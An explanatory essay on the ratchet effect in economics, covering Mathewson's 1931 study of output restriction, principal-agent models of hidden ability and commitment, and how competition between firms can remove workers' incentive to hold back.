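# The ratchet effect, competition as a remedy, and whether the remedy carries over to AI systems

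## What the ratchet effect is

The ratchet effect is an incentive problem that arises when two parties deal with each other more than once. A worker, factory or supplier holds back output, expecting that good results today will bring a harder target or lower pay tomorrow. The effect is named after the ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way, because a target may rise after a good year and then stay up. As a result, able people produce less than they would willingly produce at the current rate of pay if they trusted it to last.

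Economists discussed the problem mostly in connection with Soviet planning, but factory workers had described it earlier. Stanley Mathewson, who ran the Chamber of Commerce in Springfield, Ohio, took eleven jobs in two industrial centres because he believed the only way to learn what went on in workshops was to work in them. His book, *Restriction of Output among Unorganized Workers*, came out in 1931, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) printed a long summary that July. Mathewson and six workers who sent him reports recorded 223 instances of restriction in 105 establishments, drawing on their own observations and on interviews with about 350 workers and 65 executives.

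In one department of one of the country's largest tyre plants, for example, pieceworkers raised their earnings to $12 a day, and the company immediately cut the rate. An employee explained that everyone now knew the company would pay at most $7 for this work, and that they could do much more but took care not to. In another department, the ceiling was $9 and the rate was 10 cents a piece, so the men stopped at 90 pieces and warned every newcomer not to make more.

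An example shows why they stopped. Suppose one of these men could have built 120 pieces (the figure is invented). At 10 cents each he would have earned $12, three dollars more than his neighbours, for as long as the company kept that rate. If the company then cut the rate to 7.5 cents, he would earn $9 again for a third more work than before, and a few days of higher pay would not make up for that.

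The ratchet effect can also occur without piece rates. A man who inspected roller bearings for a time wage said that whenever he met a demand for another hundred a day, the management asked for more, and that if he once reached a high figure, it expected him to stay there. His quota rose, but his pay didn't. When managers did cut piece rates, saving money was not always their only reason. One executive said that if drill-press operators could double their earnings, they would make as much as toolmakers, and nobody would then spend years learning a skilled trade. Whatever the reason for the cut, the operator learns that producing more can lead to a lower rate.

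### The basic terms

Economists call the party that sets the contract the principal, here the tyre company, and the party that does the work the agent, here the tyre builder. The builder knows how easily he can make a tyre, but the company does not. This hidden ability is called his type. A piece rate is pay per unit of output, here 10 cents. Commitment is the principal's power to bind itself to future terms whatever it learns in the meantime. The tyre company either lacked this power or did not use it.

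A party's outside option is what it would get if it left the relationship. The quasi-rent is what the two parties gain by staying together, beyond their outside options, and it is what they can fight over. If a builder earns $7 a day and could earn $5 elsewhere for work that is no harder, he would lose $2 a day by leaving, so the company can take a good part of that $2 before he quits.

In a pooling equilibrium, able and less able agents produce the same amount, so the principal cannot tell them apart. The men who all stopped at 90 pieces were pooling. In a separating equilibrium, each type produces the amount that suits it best. The fast man builds 120 pieces and the slow man 90, so by the end of the shift the company knows which is which.

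### What the effect needs

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) lists the conditions that, in theory, must all hold for employers to cut rates and workers to hold back. The agent must have private information and take some action that the contract cannot dictate. The parties must deal with each other repeatedly, without a binding agreement that covers the whole period, and both must have something to lose by parting.

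The ratchet effect depends on private information. If the company knew exactly what each man could build, stopping at 90 would conceal nothing. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) analyzes this case for a regulator and a firm whose costs depend on its efficiency and its effort. A fully informed regulator pays the firm's manager just enough to make up for the effort, and the manager supplies the efficient amount of it. The firm earns nothing extra, but it has no reason to hold back.

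The private information also has to persist. If each builder's skill were unrelated to their skill the day before, the company couldn't use Monday's output to predict Tuesday's, and it would have no grounds for setting a new rate.

The ratchet effect can arise even if the agent knows no more than the principal at the outset. Bhaskar (2014), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, considers an employer and a worker who are equally unsure how hard a job is, for instance because the machinery is new. If the worker secretly slacks off and output is poor, the employer, who assumes normal effort, concludes that the job is hard and offers easier terms next time. Only the worker knows how little he tried, and this gives him private information about how hard the job is. Most models nevertheless start with an agent who already knows his own ability, as the tyre builders plainly did.

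It also matters that the company cannot see how hard a worker is trying. If it could observe effort and write it into the contract, it would require the fast man to carry on after his ninetieth piece. Mathewson's workers found ingenious ways to hide their effort. They slowed down when a time-study man came to set the rate, hid finished work under the bench as a "bank" for bad days, and kept better methods to themselves. In one machine plant, the workers told the inspector how much to report. When they once gave a figure about 5 per cent too high, the time-study man cut their rates. Laffont and Tirole repeat a similar story about garment workers at Levi's, who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

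Repeated dealing is the easiest condition to remove, at least in a laboratory. Charness and colleagues had students play able workers who chose between high and low output, with high output paying more on the day. In rounds that ended there, the able workers chose high output on 144 of 151 occasions, about 95 per cent. With no later contract to protect, they had no use for concealment. (The seven exceptions suggest that a few players were confused or careless, which is normal in such experiments.)

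With commitment, by contrast, the principal still learns the agent's ability but cannot act on that knowledge. If the tyre company had signed an enforceable contract to pay 10 cents a piece for five years, the fast man could have built his 120 pieces and kept the $12. Laffont and Tirole note that a regulator with this power does best to offer the same scheme in both periods, in effect promising to ignore what it learns in the first. Firms then have no reason to hold back for fear of the next contract, but some inefficiency remains because even the best one-period scheme induces less than ideal effort from all but the most efficient firms.

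Such promises are hard to make and keep. By the second period the regulator knows that it is paying more than it has to, and it will be tempted to stop. Laffont and Tirole add that one administration cannot bind the next, that contracts cost money to write, and that nobody can foresee every new task or technology. Verbal assurances do not seem to help much. The executives Mathewson met who credited new wage plans with ending restriction also said that their plants did not cut rates, but their workers believed that the plans had not ended restriction and that the plants did cut rates. Dennison, a manufacturer who contributed a chapter to the book, warned that even the most earnest verbal guarantee loses all effect once workers can interpret a single case as a breach.

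The ratchet effect also depends on how easily the worker and the company can replace each other. If a tyre builder could move to an equally good job, a rate cut would not make him worse off, because he would leave, and a company that wanted to keep him would hesitate to cut his rate. If the company can easily replace him, he has little assurance of staying long enough to enjoy the easy terms he hoped to secure by working slowly. Charness and colleagues express both points in terms of the quasi-rent. The smaller it is, the less it matters to a worker whether the firm thinks he is fast or slow, and the less he gains by hiding his speed.

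They also point to a weakness in most earlier models, which assume that every worker's outside option is equally good. That is reasonable if the alternative is unemployment, which is worth no more to a fast worker than to a slow one. But it leaves out the same work at a rival firm, which an able worker would consider first.

### Shirking, lemons and career concerns

The ratchet effect differs from shirking in its motive, though the two can look alike on the shop floor. A shirker dislikes the effort and would do as little as he could get away with whatever the rate, while the tyre builder would do more if the company could guarantee the rate. Mathewson recorded only cases where workers clearly intended to restrict output, and left out simple neglect of duty and mere disinclination to work. Some of his workers went over the same piece repeatedly to avoid turning in too much, so they probably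 saved little effort.

Not all of Mathewson's 223 instances of restriction are ratchet effects. Some construction workers strung out a job because they would be out of work when it ended, some fast workers held back to protect slower colleagues, and a few people had a grudge against the management. A bricklayer who slows down on the last wall is worried about running out of work, and he may not care what his employer learns about his speed. Mathewson did not try to measure how common restriction was, and he conceded that "people usually find what they seek". His evidence shows that some workers held back because of the ratchet effect, but not how many.

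Another related problem is the "lemons" problem, which George Akerlof described in 1970. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars withdraw because the price is too low, average quality falls, and the market can collapse. Competition does not help here, and Charness and colleagues observe that making trade easier can cause the collapse in some models of this kind.

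In both the lemons problem and the ratchet effect, one side knows something that the other does not. The owner of a good car wants to prove its quality but cannot, whereas the fast tyre builder could prove his speed in one shift but would rather not, because the company has the power to use it against him. Competition might therefore help with the ratchet effect even though it fails with lemons, since it can weaken the employer's power over the worker without giving anyone better information.

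Career concerns, meaning the effort people make to impress future employers who can see their past performance, work against the ratchet effect. In Bengt Holmström's model, a competitive market pays for past results, so the agent tries to prove that he is efficient. Laffont and Tirole contrast this with their own model, in which the agent may try to prove that he is inefficient. Workers with career concerns may even put in more effort early on than is worthwhile for anyone. Whether people show or hide how efficient they are therefore depends largely on who sees the results and what they can do with them.

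### Where else it occurs

The first large literature on the ratchet effect was about central planning. Planners typically revise a firm's incentive scheme based on its performance, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole observe in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. The manager of a Soviet-style factory therefore had to weigh the reward for a good year against the more ambitious target that would follow. *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1979) models this tradeoff mathematically. In regulation, an electric utility that cuts its costs often loses the benefit once the regulator adjusts to the lower costs, as Laffont and Tirole note. In procurement, a government that buys again from the same supplier can use what the last order cost to press for a lower price on the next.

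Studies disagree about whether competition removes the ratchet effect. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, workers nearly stopped holding back when firms competed for workers or workers competed for jobs. *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (Carmichael and Macleod, 2000) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that workers inevitably restrict output in a competitive environment and that piece rates can win their cooperation only in certain noncompetitive ones. If competition does remove the effect, we still need to know what kind of competition works, between whom, and whether it would work for AI systems, which people also buy, test and regulate based on what the systems have done before.

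## Models of one employer: why able workers hold back

The simplest models of the ratchet effect have one employer and one worker, who has nowhere better to go. Charness and colleagues built a small game of this kind with numbers that anyone can check by hand. (They also added rival firms and rival workers to it.)

### A two-stage example

A firm owns a food stand on a university campus and rents it to a worker, first for one week and then for two more. The worker pays a rental fee and keeps everything the stand produces. Producing more takes effort, and the weekly cost of that effort is 0.005 times output squared for an able worker and 0.010 times output squared for a less able one. One worker in three is able. Workers know which type they are, but the firm does not.

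Because the worker keeps all the output, he produces until the effort of making one more unit fully offsets its value. An able worker reaches that point at 100 units a week, and a less able worker at 50. The able worker's effort offsets 50 of his 100 units, which leaves a surplus of 50. For the less able worker, effort offsets 25 units and the surplus is 25. These surpluses are the most that each would pay to rent the stand for a week.

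The firm can charge the worker 15 or 33 a week, but it must charge 15 in the first week. It then sees how much the worker produced and sets the total fee for the next two weeks at 30 or 66. The table gives the worker's earnings minus the fee and the cost of effort.

| Worker | Period and fee | Produces 50 a week | Produces 100 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | First week, fee 15 | 22.5 | 35 |
| Able | Next two weeks, fee 30 | 45 | 70 |
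| Able | Next two weeks, fee 66 | 9 | 34 |
| Less able | First week, fee 15 | 10 | −15 |
| Less able | Next two weeks, fee 30 | 20 | −30 |
| Less able | Next two weeks, fee 66 | −16 | −66 |

If the game ended after one week, the able worker would produce 100 and earn 35. When there is a second stage, his choice depends on the firm's last decision, which is whether to charge a fee of 66 or 30. An able worker will accept either fee, but a less able worker will refuse to pay 66. If the firm thinks the worker is able with probability p, the high fee brings in 66p on average, while the low fee brings in 30 for certain. The high fee is therefore worth charging only if p is above 30/66, or about 45 per cent.

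Suppose that each type produced its own best output in the first week. A firm that saw 100 units would know the worker was able and would charge him 66, so he would earn 35 + 34 = 69 over the three weeks. If he produced 50 instead, the firm would take him for a less able worker and charge 30, and he would earn 22.5 + 70 = 92.5. He would give up 12.5 in the first week and gain 36 over the next two. A separating equilibrium therefore cannot last, because every able worker would earn more by producing 50.

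Suppose that everyone produces 50. The firm learns nothing about ability, so it still thinks there is a one in three chance that the worker is able. That is less than 5/11, so the firm charges 30. An able worker who produced 100 would reveal his ability, since a less able worker would lose money at that output, and he would end up with 69 instead of 92.5. Nobody gains by changing strategy, so pooling is an equilibrium, and it is the only one in pure strategies, meaning strategies that involve no randomizing.

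Letting able workers choose at random would not change this. If some of them revealed themselves, able workers would make up an even smaller share of those who produced 50, so the firm would have even less reason to charge that group the high fee, and each able worker would still do better to hide.

An able worker who hides his ability creates a surplus of 37.5 in the first week instead of 50, and the difference of 12.5 is lost. The firm collects 15 + 30 = 45 from every worker, able or not.

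An able worker who reveals himself gains 12.5 in the first week and loses 18 in each later week, so he would hide even if the second stage lasted only one week. Charness and colleagues made it longer to strengthen the temptation to hide. Drawing on Weitzman's model, they point out that the strength of the ratchet effect depends on how much the future matters, not on the number of periods as such. With more than two periods, they expect pooling early and separation near the end, though they have not proved it.

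The share of able workers matters more. If half of all workers were able, a firm that knew nothing about a worker's ability would charge 66, and able workers would gain nothing by hiding theirs. But if every able worker then produced 100, the firm would conclude that anyone producing 50 was less able and charge him 30, so able workers would again gain by hiding. As a result, five in six able workers would hide, and the firm would charge the high fee to about two-thirds of those who produced 50. Some less able workers would then lose the stand because the firm suspected they were able.

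Both fees leave the worker some of the surplus. Charness and colleagues chose them partly for realism and partly because people tend to reject offers that leave them almost nothing. In most theoretical models, the employer takes the whole surplus once it knows the worker's type, so a worker who reveals his type earns no more than he would by leaving.

### Targets that rise with past output

The firm in this example draws a conclusion from what it sees. A planner may instead follow a mechanical rule, raising next year's target whenever this year's output is high. Weitzman modelled an enterprise that faces such a rule over many periods.

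Under the simplest rule of this kind, the planner moves the target a fixed share of the way towards the output achieved each year. Suppose that share is 30 per cent, and the manager earns a bonus of 10 cents for each unit above the target and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. One extra unit this year earns 10 cents. It also raises next year's target by 0.3 units, which costs the manager 3 cents, and the following year's by 0.21 units, which costs 2.1 cents, and so on. Discounted to the present, these losses add up to 7.5 cents, so the extra unit is worth only 2.5 cents to the manager, a quarter of the stated bonus.

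In general, if b is the bonus, r the discount rate and λ the share of any extra output that the planner adds to the next target, an extra unit of output is worth b × r/(r + λ) to the manager. If the planner never revises the target, λ is zero and the manager gets the full bonus. If the manager hardly discounts the future, r is close to zero and so is the incentive. A more patient manager therefore works less, because he cares more about next year's target.

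With a fixed rule like this, the planner could restore the incentive by paying 40 cents a unit instead of 10. The weakness of this approach is that the rule is fixed. A planner who thinks about what good output reveals would choose the best new scheme each year, using what it had learned. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole modelled such a planner in 1985. Their planner deals with a firm that is one of two types, and in each period it chooses the best linear scheme, in which pay rises by the same amount for each extra unit.

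### Why the employer cannot simply buy the truth

An able worker at the food stand gains 23.5 by hiding his ability, so the firm might offer him slightly more than that to reveal it. The rules of the game do not allow this, but suppose the firm could offer a first-week bonus of 24 for producing 100 units. An able worker would then earn 93 by revealing his ability and 92.5 by hiding it. A less able worker who produced 100 units would lose 15 before the bonus, so he would end up with 9 and then refuse the high fee, whereas he can earn 30 by working at his own pace. Only able workers would take the bonus, and the firm would collect 15 − 24 + 66 = 57 from each of them, compared with 45 before.

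The bonus stops working when the future matters more. If the second stage lasts five weeks at the same weekly fees, an able worker earns 120 by revealing himself and 197.5 by hiding, so the bonus has to be at least 77.5. A less able worker earns 60 over the six weeks if he is honest, but 62.5 if he struggles through one week at 100 units, takes the bonus and leaves. Economists call this strategy take-the-money-and-run, and it would leave the firm paying large bonuses to less able workers. The firm could discourage it by demanding more than 100 units for the bonus, since extra output is harder for the less able worker, but then the able worker would also be producing units that cost more than they are worth.

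Laffont and Tirole study a regulator who needs a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods and sees only what the project costs. They prove that when ability varies continuously across firms, no first-period payment scheme, however generous, can lead every firm to reveal its ability.

The proof compares firms of nearly equal efficiency. If every firm revealed its efficiency in the first period, the regulator would leave it no profit in the second. A firm that had passed for a slightly less efficient one could meet its second-period target with slightly less effort and keep the saving. To prevent this, the regulator has to pay a first-period premium for efficiency that is at least as large as the saving. But that premium also attracts a firm slightly less efficient than the one it was meant for. The less efficient firm can work harder for one period, collect the premium, and quit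 when the regulator sets terms it cannot meet. It loses nothing by quitting, because it expected no second-period profit anyway.

Let x be the first-period premium, net of the cost of effort, for appearing one small step more efficient, and let δ be the weight firms give to the second period. Firms will refrain from understating their efficiency only if x is at least δ, and from overstating it only if x is at most zero. Since δ is positive, no premium satisfies both conditions.

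The freedom to quit distinguishes this model from older models of signalling, such as Michael Spence's. In those models, someone gains about as much by passing for slightly better than he is as he would lose by passing for slightly worse, so a scheme can balance the two. Laffont and Tirole note that their model lacks this balance, because a firm can escape the bad consequences of a false impression by leaving.

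Separation may be possible when there are only a few types, as it was with the bonus of 24. Laffont and Tirole therefore think the two-type model of Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole puts too little emphasis on pooling. As the number of types grows and the gaps between them shrink, the regulator has to set increasingly extreme cost targets to keep the types apart.

Perhaps surprisingly, this means there is more pooling when firms are more alike. If firms are nearly identical, the regulator loses very little by setting a single target for all of them. Separate targets would have to be a certain minimum distance apart, however small the differences between firms. In the case that Laffont and Tirole work out fully, that distance is δ divided by a measure of how quickly extra effort becomes harder. The regulator therefore does best either to set nearly all firms the same target or to use a very complicated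 scheme in which widely different firms still choose the same cost. Laffont and Tirole could not prove that a single common target is always best.

A regulator that anticipates the ratchet effect can also set the common target high enough to keep efficient firms reasonably busy, so pooling does not have to make every firm slack. In one standard case, average effort in the first period is the same as it would be if the regulator could commit itself, but the ratchet effect misallocates that effort. Efficient firms do too little, while the least efficient ones work harder than they would if the regulator knew everything.

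### Long relationships

Two periods are enough to produce the ratchet effect, but most jobs and supply contracts have no fixed end date. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri model a firm and a worker who may deal with each other forever, though the firm can commit only to short-term contracts. The worker is either productive or unproductive, and the firm doesn't know which. As both sides become extremely patient, only two outcomes are possible, and neither involves gradual learning. If productive workers are rare, the firm offers both types the same contract and never learns which type it has. If they are common, it gets rid of the unproductive worker at the start.

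The food stand gives a rough idea of why. Suppose the firm could charge any fee it liked, always the same one. At 25 a week, both types would rent the stand. At 50, only able workers would, and the firm would earn more on average if they made up over half of the total. With the fee at 50 from the first day, an able worker has nothing left to protect, so he has no reason to hide. The ratchet effect disappears, but so do the jobs of less able workers, although they could have produced a surplus of 25 a week. (The exact dividing line in the full model need not be one half, since the firm can also vary how much work it asks for.)

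All of this assumes that the work is equally valuable in every period. In *Progressive Learning*, Acharya and Ortner (2017) let its value to the employer vary and find that the employer can then learn about the worker, mostly when business is bad.

This example uses invented numbers and is based on their two-period version. A job costs an able worker 2 to do and a less able worker 6. It is worth 10 to the employer in good times and 5 in bad times. In good times the employer wants to hire either type, so it offers 6 and the able worker makes a profit of 4. In bad times the job is worth doing only if the worker is able, so the employer would like to make an offer that only an able worker will accept.

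If the able worker accepts such an offer, he reveals his ability and will earn no profit if times are good in the next period. Suppose the next period counts double and has a one in four chance of being good. He then gives up an expected profit of 2 × 1/4 × 4 = 2, so he will accept an offer of 4, which covers this loss and his cost of 2. The less able worker, whose cost is 6, will refuse it, so the employer learns which worker is able. If the chance of good times were three in four, the able worker would want 8, and the less able worker would accept that offer too. The able worker will accept less when good times are less likely, and the employer can separate the two only if the chance of good times is no more than one half.

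Over an infinite number of periods, the employer may learn about the worker in several steps, one bad spell at a time. It may stop before it knows everything, or it may eventually learn the worker's exact cost and earn as much as if it had always known that cost. Early luck can have lasting effects, because an employer that meets a bad spell early may learn something that another employer never does. Acharya and Ortner suggest this could help explain why firms that look the same perform differently for years. They also cite evidence that workers' productivity rises after a recession, which fits their model but also fits plenty of other explanations. Without these ups and downs, the model gives the older result that the employer learns nothing, provided the future matters enough.

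### When neither side knows how hard the job is

In all these models, the worker starts with information the employer lacks. Bhaskar showed that a worker can also create such an advantage by shirking while both sides are still learning about the job. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a worker who tries succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the job is easy and 50 per cent if it is hard, while a worker who shirks succeeds 50 per cent of the time if it is easy and 20 per cent if it is hard. At first, both sides think the job is equally likely to be easy or hard.

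A worker who shirks when the employer expects him to try ends up more optimistic than the employer that the job is easy. If he fails, the employer lowers its estimate of the chance that the job is easy to 29 per cent, but he puts it at 38 per cent because he knows the failure was partly due to his shirking. If he succeeds, the employer's estimate is 62 per cent and his is 71 per cent. The employer designs the next contract to be just acceptable to someone who shares its estimate, so the contract looks like a good deal to him.

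To stop the worker from shirking, the employer has to make his pay depend more on results. This raises the employer's costs, because workers generally dislike risk and want higher average pay if luck will decide a large part of it. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018) studies how this cost changes as the relationship gets longer. After many periods both sides will know almost exactly how hard the job is, so one might expect the problem to fade.

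A longer relationship makes the problem worse. In the second of three periods, the employer has to offer steep rewards for success to prevent shirking. These are especially attractive to a worker who is more confident of succeeding than the employer thinks he should be, and a worker can put himself in that position by shirking in the first period. The first-period rewards therefore have to be even steeper. As more periods are added, the temptation to shirk at the start grows at least in proportion to the time remaining. (The proof needs an extra condition on how results depend on effort, which always holds if the only possible results are success and failure.) Bhaskar and Mailath conclude that in a very long relationship it is never worthwhile for the employer to insist on effort in every period.

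At the food stand, able workers all produce 50 and the firm stays ignorant. In this model, by contrast, the worker does not shirk if the employer pays enough to secure effort, and both sides learn about the job together. To avoid being deceived, the employer has to offer higher wages or let the worker take it easy in some periods.

Bhaskar found a further difficulty when workers can choose any level of effort between none and the maximum. Rewards steep enough to prevent shirking tempt the worker to do too much. He earns more in the first period, and if the employer then decides that the job is easy and offers worse terms, he can quit. As a result, no contract in this model can secure a moderate level of effort in the first period. The freedom to quit causes this problem, as it did for Laffont and Tirole's regulator. Moderate effort becomes possible again if a contract binds both the employer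 and the worker for the two periods.

The results also depend on what the worker could earn elsewhere. Bhaskar and Mailath assume that this amount changes little with what people come to believe about him or the job. If it changed a great deal, good performance today would raise what he could earn elsewhere tomorrow, and he would have a reason to work harder, as in Holmström's model of career concerns.

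### What an employer can do alone

The most direct remedy is commitment. Suppose the firm at the food stand could bind itself to charge 30 in the second stage, whatever happened in the first. An able worker would produce 100 throughout and earn 35 + 70 = 105. This would recover the missing 12.5, but all of it would go to the worker, and the firm would still collect 45. The firm could do better by promising to raise the fee after high output, but only to 42. The able worker would then earn 93, slightly more than by hiding, and the firm would collect 57 from him. This works only if the firm resists charging 66 in the second stage, though it can still use what it learns to set the fee at 42.

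Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, find something similar for a shop that sells to the same customer twice. The customer's taste may change between visits, but someone who values the product highly the first time will probably do so again. If the shop could commit to future prices, it would want to reward a purchase with a lower price next time. Without commitment, it is tempted to raise the price instead, because the purchase shows that the customer is willing to pay. Customers who foresee this hold back from buying on the first visit. Under fairly standard assumptions about how tastes vary, a shop without commitment earns no more by adjusting its prices than by announcing both in advance. Banchio and Yang admit that keeping to announced prices also takes some commitment, but customers can check this more easily than a promise to use information in their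 favor.

There are also partial remedies. Laffont and Tirole mention work by Baron and Besanko in which the regulator must stay with the firm and treat it fairly in the second period, and this limited promise is enough to make separation possible. Acharya and Ortner cite a proposal by Fiocco and Strausz to let an independent third party handle the contracts. An employer can also commit in advance to moving people between jobs. A worker whose private knowledge is about the job rather than himself then gains less by making the job look hard, because someone else will be doing it next year.

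*Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) models an employer that deals indefinitely with a very large number of workers but can sign contracts for only one period at a time. A single worker whose employer breaks a promise can do little except leave. But if his colleagues find out, they can all stop trusting the employer, and it may keep its promises to avoid this.

1. In each period, the employer offers a standard contract to everyone who has not yet revealed that he is able. It pays just enough to cover a less able worker's costs, so an able worker who accepts it makes a profit.
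2. The employer also invites able workers to come forward and promises better contracts to those who do. Some of them accept in each period, while the rest keep quiet for the time being.
3. For several periods after coming forward, a worker does more work than would be efficient, and the employer pays him what that work would have cost a less able person. His workload and his pay then gradually fall.
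4. Once these payments have made up for the profit he could have earned by keeping quiet for ever, they stop. From then on, the employer pays him only what the work costs him.
5. If the employer breaks its promise to any worker, everyone sees it, and the able workers who have not yet come forward never will.

The employer pays the reward early because it would be tempted to repudiate a large debt. It cannot pay everything at once, though, because a less able worker could then claim to be able, take the money and leave. This is also why it asks for so much work during the reward period. The more work it requires, the harder the job would be for a less able worker, and the more the employer can pay without attracting him.

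Able workers have to come forward a few at a time, with no last group. After a last group came forward, the employer would have nothing more to learn and would stop paying the promised rewards. The members of that group would foresee this and keep quiet. The group before them would then be the last and would keep quiet too, and so on back to the first group. With a very large workforce, the employer can have able workers come forward in smaller and smaller groups, so that some always remain but each one eventually comes forward.

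If the employer keeps its promises for one more period, it learns about another group of workers, whom it can later use more efficiently, but it must also keep paying the rewards it owes to earlier groups. Let R be a worker's profit in each period while he is being rewarded, and H the profit he could make in each period by not revealing his type. When everyone is patient, the length of the reward period, adjusted for discounting, is the natural logarithm of R/(R − H). The employer can sustain the arrangement if the gain in surplus from knowing a worker's type exceeds this length multiplied by the profit it gives up in each period of rewards.

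In an example that Ekmekci and colleagues plot, each unit costs a less able worker 3 to produce. If it costs an able worker 2, the employer gains 0.17 per period from knowing his type, and getting him to reveal it can cost as little as 0.14, so the arrangement is worthwhile. If it costs him 2.5, the gain is only 0.07 and the cost is at least 0.085, so the employer does better to offer everyone the same contract for ever. Large differences in ability make it easier to get workers to reveal themselves because, although able workers have more to hide, the employer's gain from finding out increases by more.

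In the model, an able worker's pay jumps when the employer discovers how good he is and then declines. Ekmekci and colleagues see this pattern among IT consultants, who often earn less once a project moves from building a system to maintaining it, and among television actors who take pay cuts in later seasons. They rightly warn against reading too much into such cases, since maintenance is different work and a television series can lose its audience. If workers also become more productive with experience, their pay may level off after the initial jump instead of declining.

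Two of the assumptions are demanding. Workers have to find out when the employer breaks its word to one of them, which is more likely on a shop floor than among suppliers who never meet. The employer also has to keep needing new information. With a fixed staff, there would eventually be a last person to come forward, and patient workers would all keep quiet from the start. New recruits solve this problem because their abilities are still unknown. If staff turn over quickly enough, the arrangement can work even when the gain from knowing a worker's type would otherwise be too small. The employer then has little time to exploit workers whose type it has learned, and it always has new people to persuade.

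## Models of competition: when outside offers protect able workers

The owner of the food stand can charge an able worker 66 because the worker earns nothing if he refuses, however good he is at the job. A fast tyre builder, by contrast, could move to another plant and use his speed there.

Kanemoto and Macleod showed in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers* (1992) that this possibility can remove the ratchet effect. In their model, a worker starts at one firm, which learns about his ability from his output, and other firms can then compete to hire him. This competition lets firms use piece rates that lead every worker to produce the efficient amount. They had pointed out in a 1987 working paper, *The Ratchet Effect, the Market for Senior Workers, and Intertemporal Commitment*, that the other firms need not find out what the first one has learned.

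The food stand example shows how a rival can protect a worker it knows nothing about. Suppose a second owner on the same campus rents an identical stand to anyone for 20 a week (an invented figure). An able worker creates a surplus of 50 a week at either stand and would keep 30 of it at the second. A less able worker creates 25 and would keep 5. If the first owner learns that his worker is able and asks for more than 20, the worker moves to the second stand. The first owner can't use what he has learned to charge more than 20, so the worker has no reason to hide his ability.

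The second owner makes everyone the same offer, but an able worker gains 25 a week more from it than a less able one, which is all of the extra surplus he creates. The second owner also doesn't need to know how able a worker is, because he collects 20 from anyone and a less able worker bears the loss from his own low output. An employer who agreed to a fixed wage in advance would care a great deal about whom he hired.

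### When the secret is about the job

Competition helps a worker much less when his private information is about the job. Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, used incentive theory to examine old criticisms of piece rates, which drew on a series of failed schemes from around 1900. In his model, only the worker knows how difficult the job is and how hard he is trying. Gibbons proved that if neither the firm nor the worker can commit to future behavior, no pay scheme of any kind will stop the worker from restricting output.

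To see why outside offers don't help, suppose everyone who runs a food stand is equally able, but some stands are on busy corners and others on quiet ones. Only the person running a stand knows which kind it is. A busy corner yields a surplus of 50 a week and a quiet one 25, with the same outputs and effort costs as for the able and less able workers before. Anyone who leaves can earn 10 a week elsewhere, whichever kind of stand he runs now.

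The owner charges 15 for a corner he takes to be quiet and 40 for one he knows to be busy, and in both cases he expects to leave the worker with 10. If a worker on a busy corner produces 100 in the first week, he earns 35 and then 10 in each of the next two weeks, or 55 in all. If he produces 50 and passes the corner off as quiet, he earns 22.5 and then 35 a week, or 92.5. (An owner who learns nothing from the first week will go on charging 15 as long as fewer than three in eight corners are busy.)

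A better outside offer would not stop the worker from hiding what he knows. If he could earn 20 elsewhere instead of 10, the owner would have to lower both fees by 10, and the worker would still save 25 a week by hiding it. That would change only if the outside offer rose above 25, and then nobody would run a stand on a quiet corner.

This example also shows a limit to the argument that competition works by shrinking the quasi-rent. When the outside offer rises from 10 to 20, the quasi-rent falls from 40 to 30 on a busy corner and from 15 to 5 on a quiet one. But the worker's gain from hiding depends on the difference between these quasi-rents, which is still 25. In the earlier example, where the secret was the worker's own ability, the rival's offer left a quasi-rent of 20 for both types, so the owner had no difference to exploit. Charness and colleagues acknowledge that Kanemoto and Macleod's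 reasoning does not apply to the case Gibbons studied.

Kanemoto and Macleod suggest that the contrast may explain why piece rates are common in farm work and sales but less so in manufacturing. A fast fruit picker is fast in any orchard, whereas a machinist's secret may be that the rate for one particular part is too generous. This is plausible, though real workers often have both kinds of secret. Mathewson's workers hid both their speed and better methods, which may or may not have worked on another firm's machines.

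### Two firms for each worker

Charness and colleagues applied Kanemoto and Macleod's idea in a version of their game with two firms for each worker. In the first week, both firms ask for 15 and the worker picks one. This firm, the incumbent, sees how much he produces. The outsider sees only that he went to the other stand, and learns nothing from this because the two fees were the same. Each firm then asks for 30 or 66 for the next two weeks, without knowing the other's fee. The worker takes the lower offer, or chooses at random if they are equal.

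The outsider asks for 30 whatever it expects the incumbent to do. If the incumbent asks for 30, the outsider earns 15 on average by asking for the same, since it gets the worker half the time, and nothing by asking for 66. If the incumbent asks for 66, the outsider can earn 30 for certain by asking for 30. If it also asked for 66, it would get the worker half the time, and only if he was able, so it would earn on average 33 times the probability it gives to his being able. This is more than 30 only if that probability is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and the outsider knows only that one worker in three is able.

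Even if the incumbent is certain that its worker is able, it cannot profit from that knowledge. If it asks for 66, the worker leaves and it earns nothing. If it asks for 30, it earns 15 on average, so it asks everyone for 30. An able worker therefore pays the same fee in the second stage whether or not he has shown his ability, so he produces 100 from the start and earns 35 + 70 = 105. Charness and colleagues show that this is the only equilibrium.

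With one firm and one worker, the firm would charge the high fee of 66 once it was 45 per cent sure that the worker was able. With a rival, it would have to be 90 per cent sure, because even if both firms ask for the high fee, each gets the worker only half the time. The worker is therefore protected partly because the rival has not seen the worker's output and cannot be that sure. If nearly everyone were able, the rival could be confident enough to ask for 66 without seeing any output.

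The result also holds when moving costs are small. Charness and colleagues consider workers who tend to stay with the incumbent when the two offers are equal. The outsider then has even less reason to ask for 66, and the incumbent still loses the worker if it asks for that much. Large moving costs would change the result. An able worker saves 36 by switching from a fee of 66 to one of 30, so if moving cost him more than 36, he would stay and pay the 66, and he would again do better to hide his ability.

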